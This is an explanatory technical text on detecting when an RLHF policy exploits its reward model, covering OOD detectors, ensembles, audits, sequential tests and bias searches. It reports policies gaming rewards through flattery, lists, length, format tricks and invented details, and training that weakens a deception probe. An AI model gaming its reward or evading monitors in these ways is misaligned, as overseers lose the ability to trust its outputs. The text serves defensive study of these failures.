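Developers could check whether the reward model still scores the policy's responses accurately by collecting new human labels on them, but a policy can generate thousands of responses in the time a person needs to compare a few. Developers can also look for warning signs in the unlabeled text. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* is a score meant to flag inputs unlike the reward model's training data.

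You can't measure a reward model's accuracy from unlabeled text alone, because the same text is compatible with different human preferences. A detector can only pick out responses for a closer look, and it will sometimes flag an excellent response because it is unfamiliar, or miss a familiar-looking one that the reward model has badly misjudged.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the most common methods for detecting unfamiliar input make mistakes by design. Some treat high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar input, but a reward model should also be uncertain when comparing two familiar responses of equal quality. Others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, but these features may leave out whatever makes the new input different. Li and colleagues find that larger models,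 more data and better uncertainty estimates don't solve the problem.

A detector's results also depend on the text it treats as normal. If that text comes from the starting policy, the detector can detect the policy's drift during training, but not whether a reward model trained on human writing was already unreliable on that text.

### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector from classification, where a model gives each possible class a number called a logit. Training raises a class's logit on examples of that class, so if all the logits are low, the input probably resembles none of the training examples. The *energy score* combines the logits into one number. For a reward model, the researchers treat the two responses in a pair as the classes and their scores, $r_0$ and $r_1$, as the logits:

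$$E = -\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big) = -\max(r_0, r_1) - \log\big(1 + e^{-|r_0 - r_1|}\big)$$

The energy equals the higher score with its sign reversed, minus at most 0.69. High energy is supposed to mean unfamiliar text. The reward model's confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, while energy depends mainly on their level. Scores of 5 and 3 give a preference probability of 0.88, as do scores of −3 and −5, but the energy is −5.1 for the first pair and 2.9 for the second.

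The method uses only the reward model's scores, so it works even without access to the model's internal representations or training data. LeVine and colleagues tested it on the translated summaries from their accuracy and calibration experiment.

| Translated text | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

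AUROC is the chance that a random translated pair has higher energy than a random English pair, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how many English pairs the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the translated ones. If 50 of 1,000 pairs had translated responses, the detector would catch about 48 of them at that threshold and also flag 679 of the 950 English pairs, so about 7% of the flagged pairs would be translated.

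Energy did detect scrambled text better than confidence did, and it worked better the more words the researchers changed. But neither translation nor random editing involves optimization, where the energy score has a more serious problem. A reward model's score measures quality, not resemblance to the training data. Two familiar but poor responses both score low, which gives them high energy and triggers a false warning. A policy that learns to exploit the reward model gets higher scores. If both scores in a typical pair rise by 4, the energy falls by 4 and the text appears more familiar, so the energy score misses the overrated responses that matter most in training.

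The energy also depends on the arbitrary offset in the scores. Adding 3 to the score of every response to a prompt lowers the energy by 3 but changes no preference.

### Distance inside the reward model

Before a reward model outputs a score, it converts the response into a long list of numbers called a *hidden representation*. Responses with equal scores can have very different representations, so a shift detector that uses the representations has more information than one that uses only the scores.

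A useful distance has to allow for how much normal responses vary. Suppose two numbers describe each response, and among normal responses the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. A response 1 unit from the average on the first number is ordinary, but a response 1 unit from the average on the second is 10 standard deviations away. *Mahalanobis distance* makes this adjustment and also accounts for correlations between the numbers:

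$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Here $s$ is the response's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the normal representations. The two responses in the example have distances of 1 and 10.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM to make this distance informative. Its encoder describes each response by a normal distribution over representations, and the score comes from a random draw from that distribution. Training maximizes

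$$\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) - \gamma\,\big[\text{KL}(\text{chosen}) + \text{KL}(\text{rejected})\big]$$

where each KL term measures how far a response's distribution is from a standard normal one, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of these terms. Encoding any detail of a response increases its KL term, so the network does best by keeping only the details that help predict people's choices. This design is called an *information bottleneck*.

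The detector then works in four steps:

1. Compute InfoRM's representations of responses from the starting policy, and find their mean and covariance.
2. Compute $D^2$ for each response from the current policy.
3. Convert $D^2$ into a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting policy would be at least as far from the mean. If the starting policy's representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers.
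4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

With two numbers, the p-value is $e^{-D^2/2}$. It is 0.61 for the response at distance 1 and practically zero for the one at distance 10. If the policy hasn't changed, the share of outliers should be about 1%.

The tests covered policies based on four language models, with prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified responses that exploited the reward model, having been told to look for excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and verbose or repetitive text. These responses were consistently outliers, far from the starting policy's responses, while the trained policies' other responses were not. When a policy trained against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and rose sharply later. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also fell in the later stages, so the rise in outliers may come too late to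 prevent the damage.

This is good evidence that the measure detects conspicuous failures, but GPT-4's instructions didn't cover subtler ones, such as a fluent answer with a false claim. InfoRM might be especially bad at detecting these. If labelers rarely noticed factual errors, accuracy would have done little to predict their choices, so training would have done little to preserve information about accuracy in the bottleneck. True and false answers could then have nearly the same representation. The measure can also give false positives, because a policy that learns a useful new way of answering would produce outliers too.

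Developers can't simply apply the method to an existing reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to exploited responses. Even with InfoRM, Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate exploited responses from normal ones. The researchers also removed unusual responses from the starting policy's sample to bring it closer to a normal distribution. This probably makes the estimated covariance too small, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may count as outliers.

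Raw representations also performed poorly in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which tests whether small edits can change a reward model's choice. One kind of edit adds a safety warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The detector uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. When the researchers set up detectors on one group of edits and applied them to edits with a different format and vocabulary, the sparse features still worked much better than the raw representations, which stayed close to chance. Such a detector needs no new human labels because the developer makes the edits. But it learns from edits the developer has already thought of, so it could miss new ones the policy finds.

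The policy's hidden representations can also signal shift. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy's representations of eight overoptimized responses differed clearly from those of eight normal ones. This comparison illustrates the idea, but sixteen responses are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

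### Prediction error

Another way to detect unusual text is to train a second network on typical text and see where it fails. In reinforcement learning, agents often earn a bonus for exploring situations that such a network predicts badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts this idea by turning the bonus into a penalty.

They take the hidden representation from one layer of a fixed reward model, $T(x,y)$, and train a smaller network, $P(x,y)$, to reproduce it. The training text consists of the policy's own responses to prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and needs no labels. The smaller network should reproduce the representation well for typical responses and poorly for unusual ones. In best-of-n sampling, the developer then picks the response with the highest

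$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers put the scores and the errors on the same scale first, so that neither dominates just because of its units.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, an OpenAssistant reward model, and answer keys to check the selected answers. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples per problem. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside math.

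| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest prediction error only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The reward model's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% across all sample counts, so the penalty prevented the decline and slightly improved on the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. This result reflects the reward model's poor performance on those problems as much as the detector's quality.

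Some of the gain may come from recognizing the right format. In one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long and wrong. It computed half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's, and it didn't give the final answer in the required form. The penalty moved it from 1st to 996th place. Yu and colleagues suggest that the missing format made the response unusual. The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard also suggests that format matters, because many of the questions are multiple-choice and guessing would score higher. Many of the selected answers were probably in a form that the automatic grader couldn't read. If so, prediction error might help much less on open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

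Surprisingly, versions of the smaller network that reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately were worse detectors. At the largest sample size, accuracy was 81.3–82.2% for versions with reconstruction errors of 0.24 to 0.28, but 78.4–80.2% with an error of 0.127. A very capable network can apparently reproduce the representations of unusual text too, which leaves no error to detect. The choice of target also mattered. When the network had to reproduce the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy with 512 samples was at most 74.9%, whatever the strength of the penalty.

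Prediction error can't flag a mistake that the policy makes routinely, because that mistake is part of the typical text. If the starting policy often invents references and the reward model scores them highly, the smaller network learns to predict them. The penalty also falls on rare, excellent answers, which a developer who samples 512 responses presumably hopes to find.

### Disagreement between reward models

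An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same task with some difference between them, such as different random starting weights. Where the data determine the right score, the members should agree, so disagreement is a sign that the data leave the score open. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the $K$ members' scores:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

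Five scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Scores of 0, 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 4 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.77.

The arbitrary offset can make ensemble members appear to disagree when they don't. If one member scores two responses 5 and 3 while another scores them 1 and −1, both predict the same preference, yet their scores for the first response have a standard deviation of 2.8. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

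Training several full-sized reward models is expensive. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, covers four cheaper methods:

- **Several heads.** The members share one frozen language model, and each adds its own small network on top.
- **Several adapters.** Each member adds a small set of trainable weights throughout the shared model, a technique called LoRA.
- **Dropout.** A single model scores the same response several times with random parts of its last hidden layer switched off, and the repeated scores take the place of the members.
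- **A Bayesian linear head.** The score is a weighted sum of the features in the response's hidden representation, $z$. Instead of training several sets of weights, the method estimates how uncertain one set is.

For the Bayesian head, the uncertainty has a simple formula:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z} \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose 1,000 training pairs differ by 1 unit on length only, 10 pairs differ by 1 unit on accuracy only, and $\lambda = 1$. Then the uncertainty is about 0.03 for a response that measures 1 unit on length only and 0.30 for one that measures 1 unit on accuracy only. This uncertainty is closely related to the feature coverage from covariate-shift theory,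 but it is computed for each response. It has the same weakness, which is that a difference the features don't represent can't add uncertainty.

Some *distributional* reward models instead predict a mean and a variance for each response's score, or a range of possible scores. The scores may spread out because people disagree about the response, which more data wouldn't change, or because the reward model has seen too few similar responses. A predicted variance that captures only human disagreement can be high for a familiar but controversial answer and low for an unfamiliar one.

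*RewardUQ* trained its reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on the original RewardBench. Its main measure adds credit for correct rankings in which the two responses' score ranges don't overlap, and subtracts credit for wrong ones. For example, if two responses score 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5, the ranges don't overlap, and the probability that people prefer the first is between $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$.

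The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Bayesian heads and ensembles of heads improved a lot when the frozen model had already been trained as a reward model, probably because its features were better suited to the task. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether any of the methods would detect a policy exploiting the reward model.

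Variance estimates from small ensembles are also noisy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that with normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. A high variance for a single response could easily be due to chance, but the average variance over thousands of responses is much more stable.

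Their paper also derives how uncertainty should lower a score. If the reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where $\beta$ controls the degree of caution, with smaller values being more cautious. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the ensemble's mean. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the lowest member's score. For normally distributed rewards it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Developers were already using versions of all three rules, and the formula shows what each one assumes.

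The variance rule can be badly wrong when the members split into groups that disagree. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2. With $\beta = 10$, the exact formula and the variance rule both give about 1.06. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives −1.8, but the variance rule gives −13, far below the lowest score any member gave. The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula is only as accurate as the distribution used in it.

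### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models reveals a shift. At each model size, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models using different seeds. On held-out summaries and dialogues, the 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy. They disagreed much more on text that was selected for high scores or written by a policy trained to get them. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. As a policy was trained, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

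Average disagreement between ensemble members can therefore rise as a policy drifts, and measuring it requires no new labels. How much it rises depends on what the members have in common. Reward models built on the same pretrained model agreed more with one another and gave overly high scores to one another's top choices. Shared pretraining may also have hidden some of the overoptimization in Anthropic's early comparison of two reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

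Ensemble members still shared mistakes even when they were pretrained differently. In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of responses contained lists, and lists were no more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, and three of the five members produced the same result when used alone. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving less that could be wrong.

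Simple algebra shows why variance misses such errors. Write each member's score as

$$r_k = r_{\text{true}} + b + \epsilon_k$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $\epsilon_k$ is the member's own error. The mean score contains $b$, but each member's difference from the mean is $\epsilon_k - \bar\epsilon$, so $b$ cancels out of the variance completely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for training. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best under the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

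Eisenstein and colleagues add that reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for text far from the training data. For example, all the reward models in an ensemble may have learned that slightly longer summaries are better, and may apply this rule to summaries far longer than any they saw in training. Suppose they add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for each unit of extra length. For a summary 10 units longer than normal, the bonuses range from 9 to 11. The models disagree more than they would about a slightly longer summary, but subtracting their disagreement would hardly reduce the bonus.

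Ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data can give opposite signals. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares policies trained with different settings of DPO's $\beta$, which controls how strongly DPO holds a policy to its reference model. It measures the cosine distance between the reward model's representation of a policy's responses and the average representation of UltraFeedback text, part of the reward model's training data. At every step, a higher $\beta$ gave responses that were closer to the training data but had higher ensemble uncertainty. The paper suggests that uncertainty rose because the responses became less varied and fell in a narrow region where the ensemble members disagreed. The distance measure may also be at fault, because a single average describes a varied dataset crudely, and cosine distance failed to identify exploited responses in InfoRM's representations.

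A developer would have thought the high-$\beta$ policies were safer if they tracked only distance, but less safe if they tracked only disagreement. We can't tell from these two signals alone which conclusion was right.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Imperfect uncertainty estimates are still useful if they find more errors than random checks would. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used them to decide when to consult DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that judges more accurately than their reward model but is much slower.

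Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary offset. An extra layer records which kinds of pairs were common in training and uses this to compute an uncertainty for each new pair. The uncertainty is close to 1 near the training data and grows with distance from them. Because it is separate from the predicted difference, it helps distinguish a close call between familiar responses from a guess about unfamiliar ones. The researchers send only the unfamiliar pairs to the judge, since more expertise may not help with close calls on which people themselves disagree.

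The table compares this approach with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The reward model was trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect small changes in content despite differences in style.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
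| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the judge the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved 69% of the improvement it could provide. Judging time fell less than the number of calls because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24% took 540 seconds, about as long as judging a random 43%. In that time, selecting by uncertainty gained 1.5 points more than random selection.

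This detector misses errors on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the better response has a less appealing style. The reward model alone was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, worse than guessing. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 65.3%, but using the judge for every pair would have reached 78.9%. So in at least 13.6% of pairs, the reward model was wrong, the judge would have been right, and the uncertainty was too low to send the pair to the judge. Apparently, attractive formatting was familiar enough to keep the uncertainty low.

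Training with the method also gave slightly better results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number of random ones. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The judge's own mistakes would also remain, and a policy might learn to exploit those instead.

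### Cheap training indicators

Developers can compute some indicators from data that a training run already produces. Each one has blind spots and innocent explanations.

| Indicator | How to compute it | What it misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average log-probability ratio between the current and starting policies | A rare trick that needs little change | A large but genuine improvement |
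| Length | Average number of tokens per response | Errors that don't change the length | Harder problems that need longer answers |
| Repeated phrasing | Share of responses with the most common opening, or with repeated phrases | Varied text that is wrong | A task with a required format |
| Upper tail of scores | Share of responses scoring above the top 1% of the preference data | Overrated responses with ordinary scores | Responses that really are better |

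KL divergence is the most popular of these signals, but it can stay low while a policy exploits the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a flattering tone, which adds very little to the divergence.

Changes in length are hard to interpret without knowing the task. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, exploiting the reward model made ordinary summaries longer and fact-checked summaries shorter. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's math run, answers grew longer without earning more reward, but the reward stayed roughly calibrated, so an alarm based on length alone would have stopped a healthy run.

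Repeated phrasing becomes visible only across many responses. In the short-story experiment with direct and reasoning judges, counting how often each first line appeared in a few hundred stories would have taken almost no effort and immediately revealed the opening that one policy used most, though not whether readers minded the repetition.

A developer can tell from the upper tail of the scores when the reward model is working at or beyond the edge of its training examples, as it was when Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to any unhappy user. But some movement into the tail is expected, because optimization is meant to raise scores. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the chance that it falls in the starting policy's top 1% is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, even if the reward model is perfect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*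 (2025) recommends the more specific check of looking for responses that score unusually high but get little support from independent evaluations.

Some developers also watch for the training loss to level off. *EvalStop* (2026), which studies when to stop RLHF runs on shared computing systems, found that stopping runs when the loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of those exploiting their reward model and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. If half of all runs were exploiting the reward model, a run flagged by this rule would have only a 61% chance of being one of them. The loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run. A detector that used separate evaluations of the policy's performance stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

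## Testing the reward model with fresh labels and deliberate probes

Unlabeled text can show that a policy's responses have changed, but only new labels can show whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. The most direct check is a labeled audit, which a developer can repeat at set intervals, such as every 50 training steps:

1. Have the current policy write two responses to each of a few hundred prompts.
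2. Ask people, or a checker that is more reliable than the reward model, to pick the better response without seeing the scores.
3. Count how often the reward model picks the same one.
4. Compare the result with earlier audits.

An answer key or a set of tests can check math or code, so labels cost almost nothing. Labels for stories or advice usually have to come from people, so the cost of an audit depends on how many labels it needs.

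### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a reward model was 75% accurate at the start of training, and the developer wants to know if its accuracy has fallen to 65%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy hasn't fallen, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has. The number of labeled pairs needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

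where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates of agreement before and after the fall, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With $p_0 = 0.75$ and $p_1 = 0.65$, the audit needs about 125 labels.

That figure assumes every label is right. If labelers pick the better response with probability $c$, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a reward model with accuracy $a$ agrees with them on a fraction $ac + (1-a)(1-c)$ of the pairs. Labeling errors therefore make the fall in accuracy look smaller.

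| Labelers pick the better response | Agreement before the fall | Agreement after the fall | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 75% | 65% | 125 |
| 90% | 70% | 62% | 210 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 590 |
| 60% | 55% | 53% | 3,800 |

Labeling more pairs once each is cheaper here than collecting several labels per pair, because the policy can write new pairs at almost no cost. With labelers who are right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, which cuts the number of pairs needed to about 300 but raises the number of labels to about 890.

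The calculation also treats the starting accuracy as known. A reward model's accuracy on Reddit votes is the wrong baseline for an audit by hired labelers, so the same labelers should also judge pairs from the start of training. If the developer estimates the starting and later accuracies from samples of equal size, each sample needs about 260 labels if the labelers are always right and 1,190 if they are right 75% of the time.

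More labels don't help if the labelers share the reward model's mistakes, such as preferring fluent answers with false details. It also helps to have two people each label some of the same pairs, because lower agreement between them would suggest the policy's responses have become harder to tell apart.

The developer can use the same labels to recalibrate the reward model's probabilities. Afrin and Shihab found that as few as 16 labels can help.

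### Which responses to label

A random sample of the policy's responses is a poor way to find the errors that matter most in training. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores these bad responses above all the others. A sample of 590 random pairs would contain about one, and ranking it wrongly wouldn't noticeably change the measured accuracy. Among the top 1% of responses by score, however, 1 in 10 is bad, so if the developer asks people to compare 60 of these responses, each with an ordinary response to the same prompt, about six will be bad. Finding 60 such responses means scoring about 6,000, which takes only computing time.

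A developer who oversamples high-scoring pairs in an audit has to correct for this when reporting overall accuracy. Suppose a tenth of all pairs are high-scoring, and the reward model is right on 50% of those and 78% of the rest. If the developer labels 300 pairs of each kind, a simple average gives 64%, which looks like a serious decline. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 78% = 75.2%.

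Compared with using 600 random pairs, oversampling high-scoring pairs raises the standard error of overall accuracy slightly, from 1.8 points to 2.2, but lowers the standard error for the high-scoring pairs from 6.5 points to 2.9.

Developers can also automate the choice of which samples to label. *CELEUS* (2026) bases this choice on information available before labeling, such as a second model's prediction of the error on each sample. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if the developer checks the results after every label.

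Oversampling by score can still miss a failure limited to one kind of prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic and one grading criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a strong judge graded 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of grading. Separate results for stories, advice and factual questions are therefore useful, although each group needs enough labels of its own.

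### Checking more than once

A developer who audits repeatedly will eventually get a false alarm. If ten audits each use fresh labels and a 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, even if the reward model's accuracy never changes. Checking more often raises that chance. Li tested a common method of monitoring a judge, repeating an ordinary significance test on a moving window of results after every new observation. It raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When the judge did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

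A *sequential test* avoids this problem by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes such a test as a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1, bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong each time a label arrives, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing is wrong, the probability of ever reaching that threshold is at most $\alpha$, whatever the betting strategy.

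For the fall from 75% to 65%, with perfect labels, the wealth changes with each label as follows:

$$\text{wealth} \times \begin{cases} 0.35/0.25 = 1.40 & \text{if the reward model is wrong} \\ 0.65/0.75 = 0.87 & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

At 75% accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.40 + 0.75 × 0.87 ≈ 1, so wealth does not grow on average. At 65% accuracy, wealth reaches 20, the threshold for raising an alarm in a 5% test, after roughly 125 labels on average. At 55% accuracy, this takes about 40 labels. A sequential test therefore needs about as many labels as a single fixed test when accuracy falls by the expected amount, and far fewer when the fall is large.

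These bets work badly if the reward model is reliable at first and becomes unreliable later, as we would expect during training. At 75% accuracy, wealth usually shrinks, because gains and losses multiply. After 500 labels, it has typically fallen to about 1/100,000 of its starting value, and the test needs almost 600 more labels to detect a fall in accuracy to 65%. The simplest remedy is to restart the test at every audit. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm over ten audits at 5% raises the threshold from 20 to 200, and the average number of labels needed to detect the fall rises to about 215 per audit.

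Sequential tests also let an auditor follow up on suspicions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the betting approach to targeted audits, in which the auditor chooses what to test next based on the failures found so far. An ordinary significance test would be invalid here because it requires a plan fixed in advance.

An automated judge can modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge labels every pair, people label a random sample, and the average difference between the human and judge labels on that sample is used to correct the judge's bias. *Optimal Labelling Designs* cites a 2025 result that this saves at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In an audit, that model is the reward model, so a judge no more accurate than the reward model could at best cut 590 human labels to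 295.

### When the gold evaluator changes

To reduce the number of human labels they need, many developers audit the reward model with a stronger language model, whose judgments they treat as the gold standard. This judge can become unreliable if it changes or if the policy's outputs drift away from the kinds of text it evaluates well.

Li's method detects changes in the judge. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a group of human-labeled responses, called *anchors*. The judge regularly regrades some of them, and a sequential test tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main quality monitor does, or soon after, the method attributes the problem to the judge.

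Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge in 60 runs, and the method always detected the change and never attributed it to the product being monitored. Li also gave the judge stricter grading instructions, which made the product appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed this apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs when Li repeated the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts.

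Fixed anchors can't detect the most important problem here, which is that the policy may start producing text that the judge misgrades. An unchanged judge will still grade the old anchors as accurately as ever. The gold judge in the short-story experiment, for example, would still match 79% of the Reddit votes on human-written stories after any amount of policy training. To check a gold judge on the current policy's text, the developer needs some human labels on that text.

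A gold evaluator can also become less accurate even if its scores are never used in training. In preliminary experiments at Aether Research, described in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate. Training against the probe could also weaken the monitor. A policy that learns to fool one evaluator may also fool others, especially if they rely on similar cues.

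### Rewording tests

Audits detect problems after they have appeared in the policy's responses. Developers can also test the reward model before training the policy, by changing text in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking. If they make the same harmless change to both responses in a labeled pair, the old label still applies, so the test needs no new labels.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the original RewardBench. These included paraphrasing, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around the text, and renaming the variables in a program. All ten reward models they tested, which were among the best on the original benchmark, became substantially less accurate, and some changes pushed accuracy below 50%. Under 18 of the 28 changes, the scalar reward model that had been the most accurate of the seven tested no longer ranked first.

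In every math problem in the benchmark, the correct solution gave its answer in one format and the wrong solution used another. The researchers exposed this flaw by swapping the formats. One reward model's accuracy then dropped from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had relied partly on the format.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that handles rewording better leads to better responses. They trained two reward models on the same data, but penalized one for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The table shows both models' accuracy.

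| Type of prompt | Standard: original text | Standard: changed text | Penalized: original text | Penalized: changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Math and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalized model was less accurate on the original text in all four categories, so a developer using the standard benchmark would have rejected it. Yet when each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, or chose examples for training a policy, the penalized model gave better results, with a win rate of up to 59%. This is some evidence that rewording tests measure something useful that ordinary accuracy doesn't. However, the same Llama model wrote the paraphrases and judged the final responses, so the penalized model may have learned some of that judge's preferences.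 The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning, which tends to exploit a reward model's errors more.

Generative judges can fail a similar test that changes their instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewords the rubric instead of the response and checks whether a safety judge's verdicts stay the same. "Policy" in the title means the safety rules, not the language model being trained.

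### Automated searches for biases

Rewording tests only cover changes that a researcher has thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to look for others. One model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make responses worse according to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generates variations on them and repeats the test.

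The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics. For 10 of them, tests on new prompts confirmed that the reward model significantly favored the feature and the judge significantly disfavored it. These included a preference for three spaces between words and a preference for advising people to see a mental health professional when they wanted their belief in a conspiracy theory affirmed. The second resembles the habit that Anthropic's early policies developed.

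The most worrying result came from prompts about events that never happened, where adding invented details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 92% chance that people prefer the invented version, but Claude preferred it in only 16% of pairs. Training a policy on these scores would strongly reward making things up.

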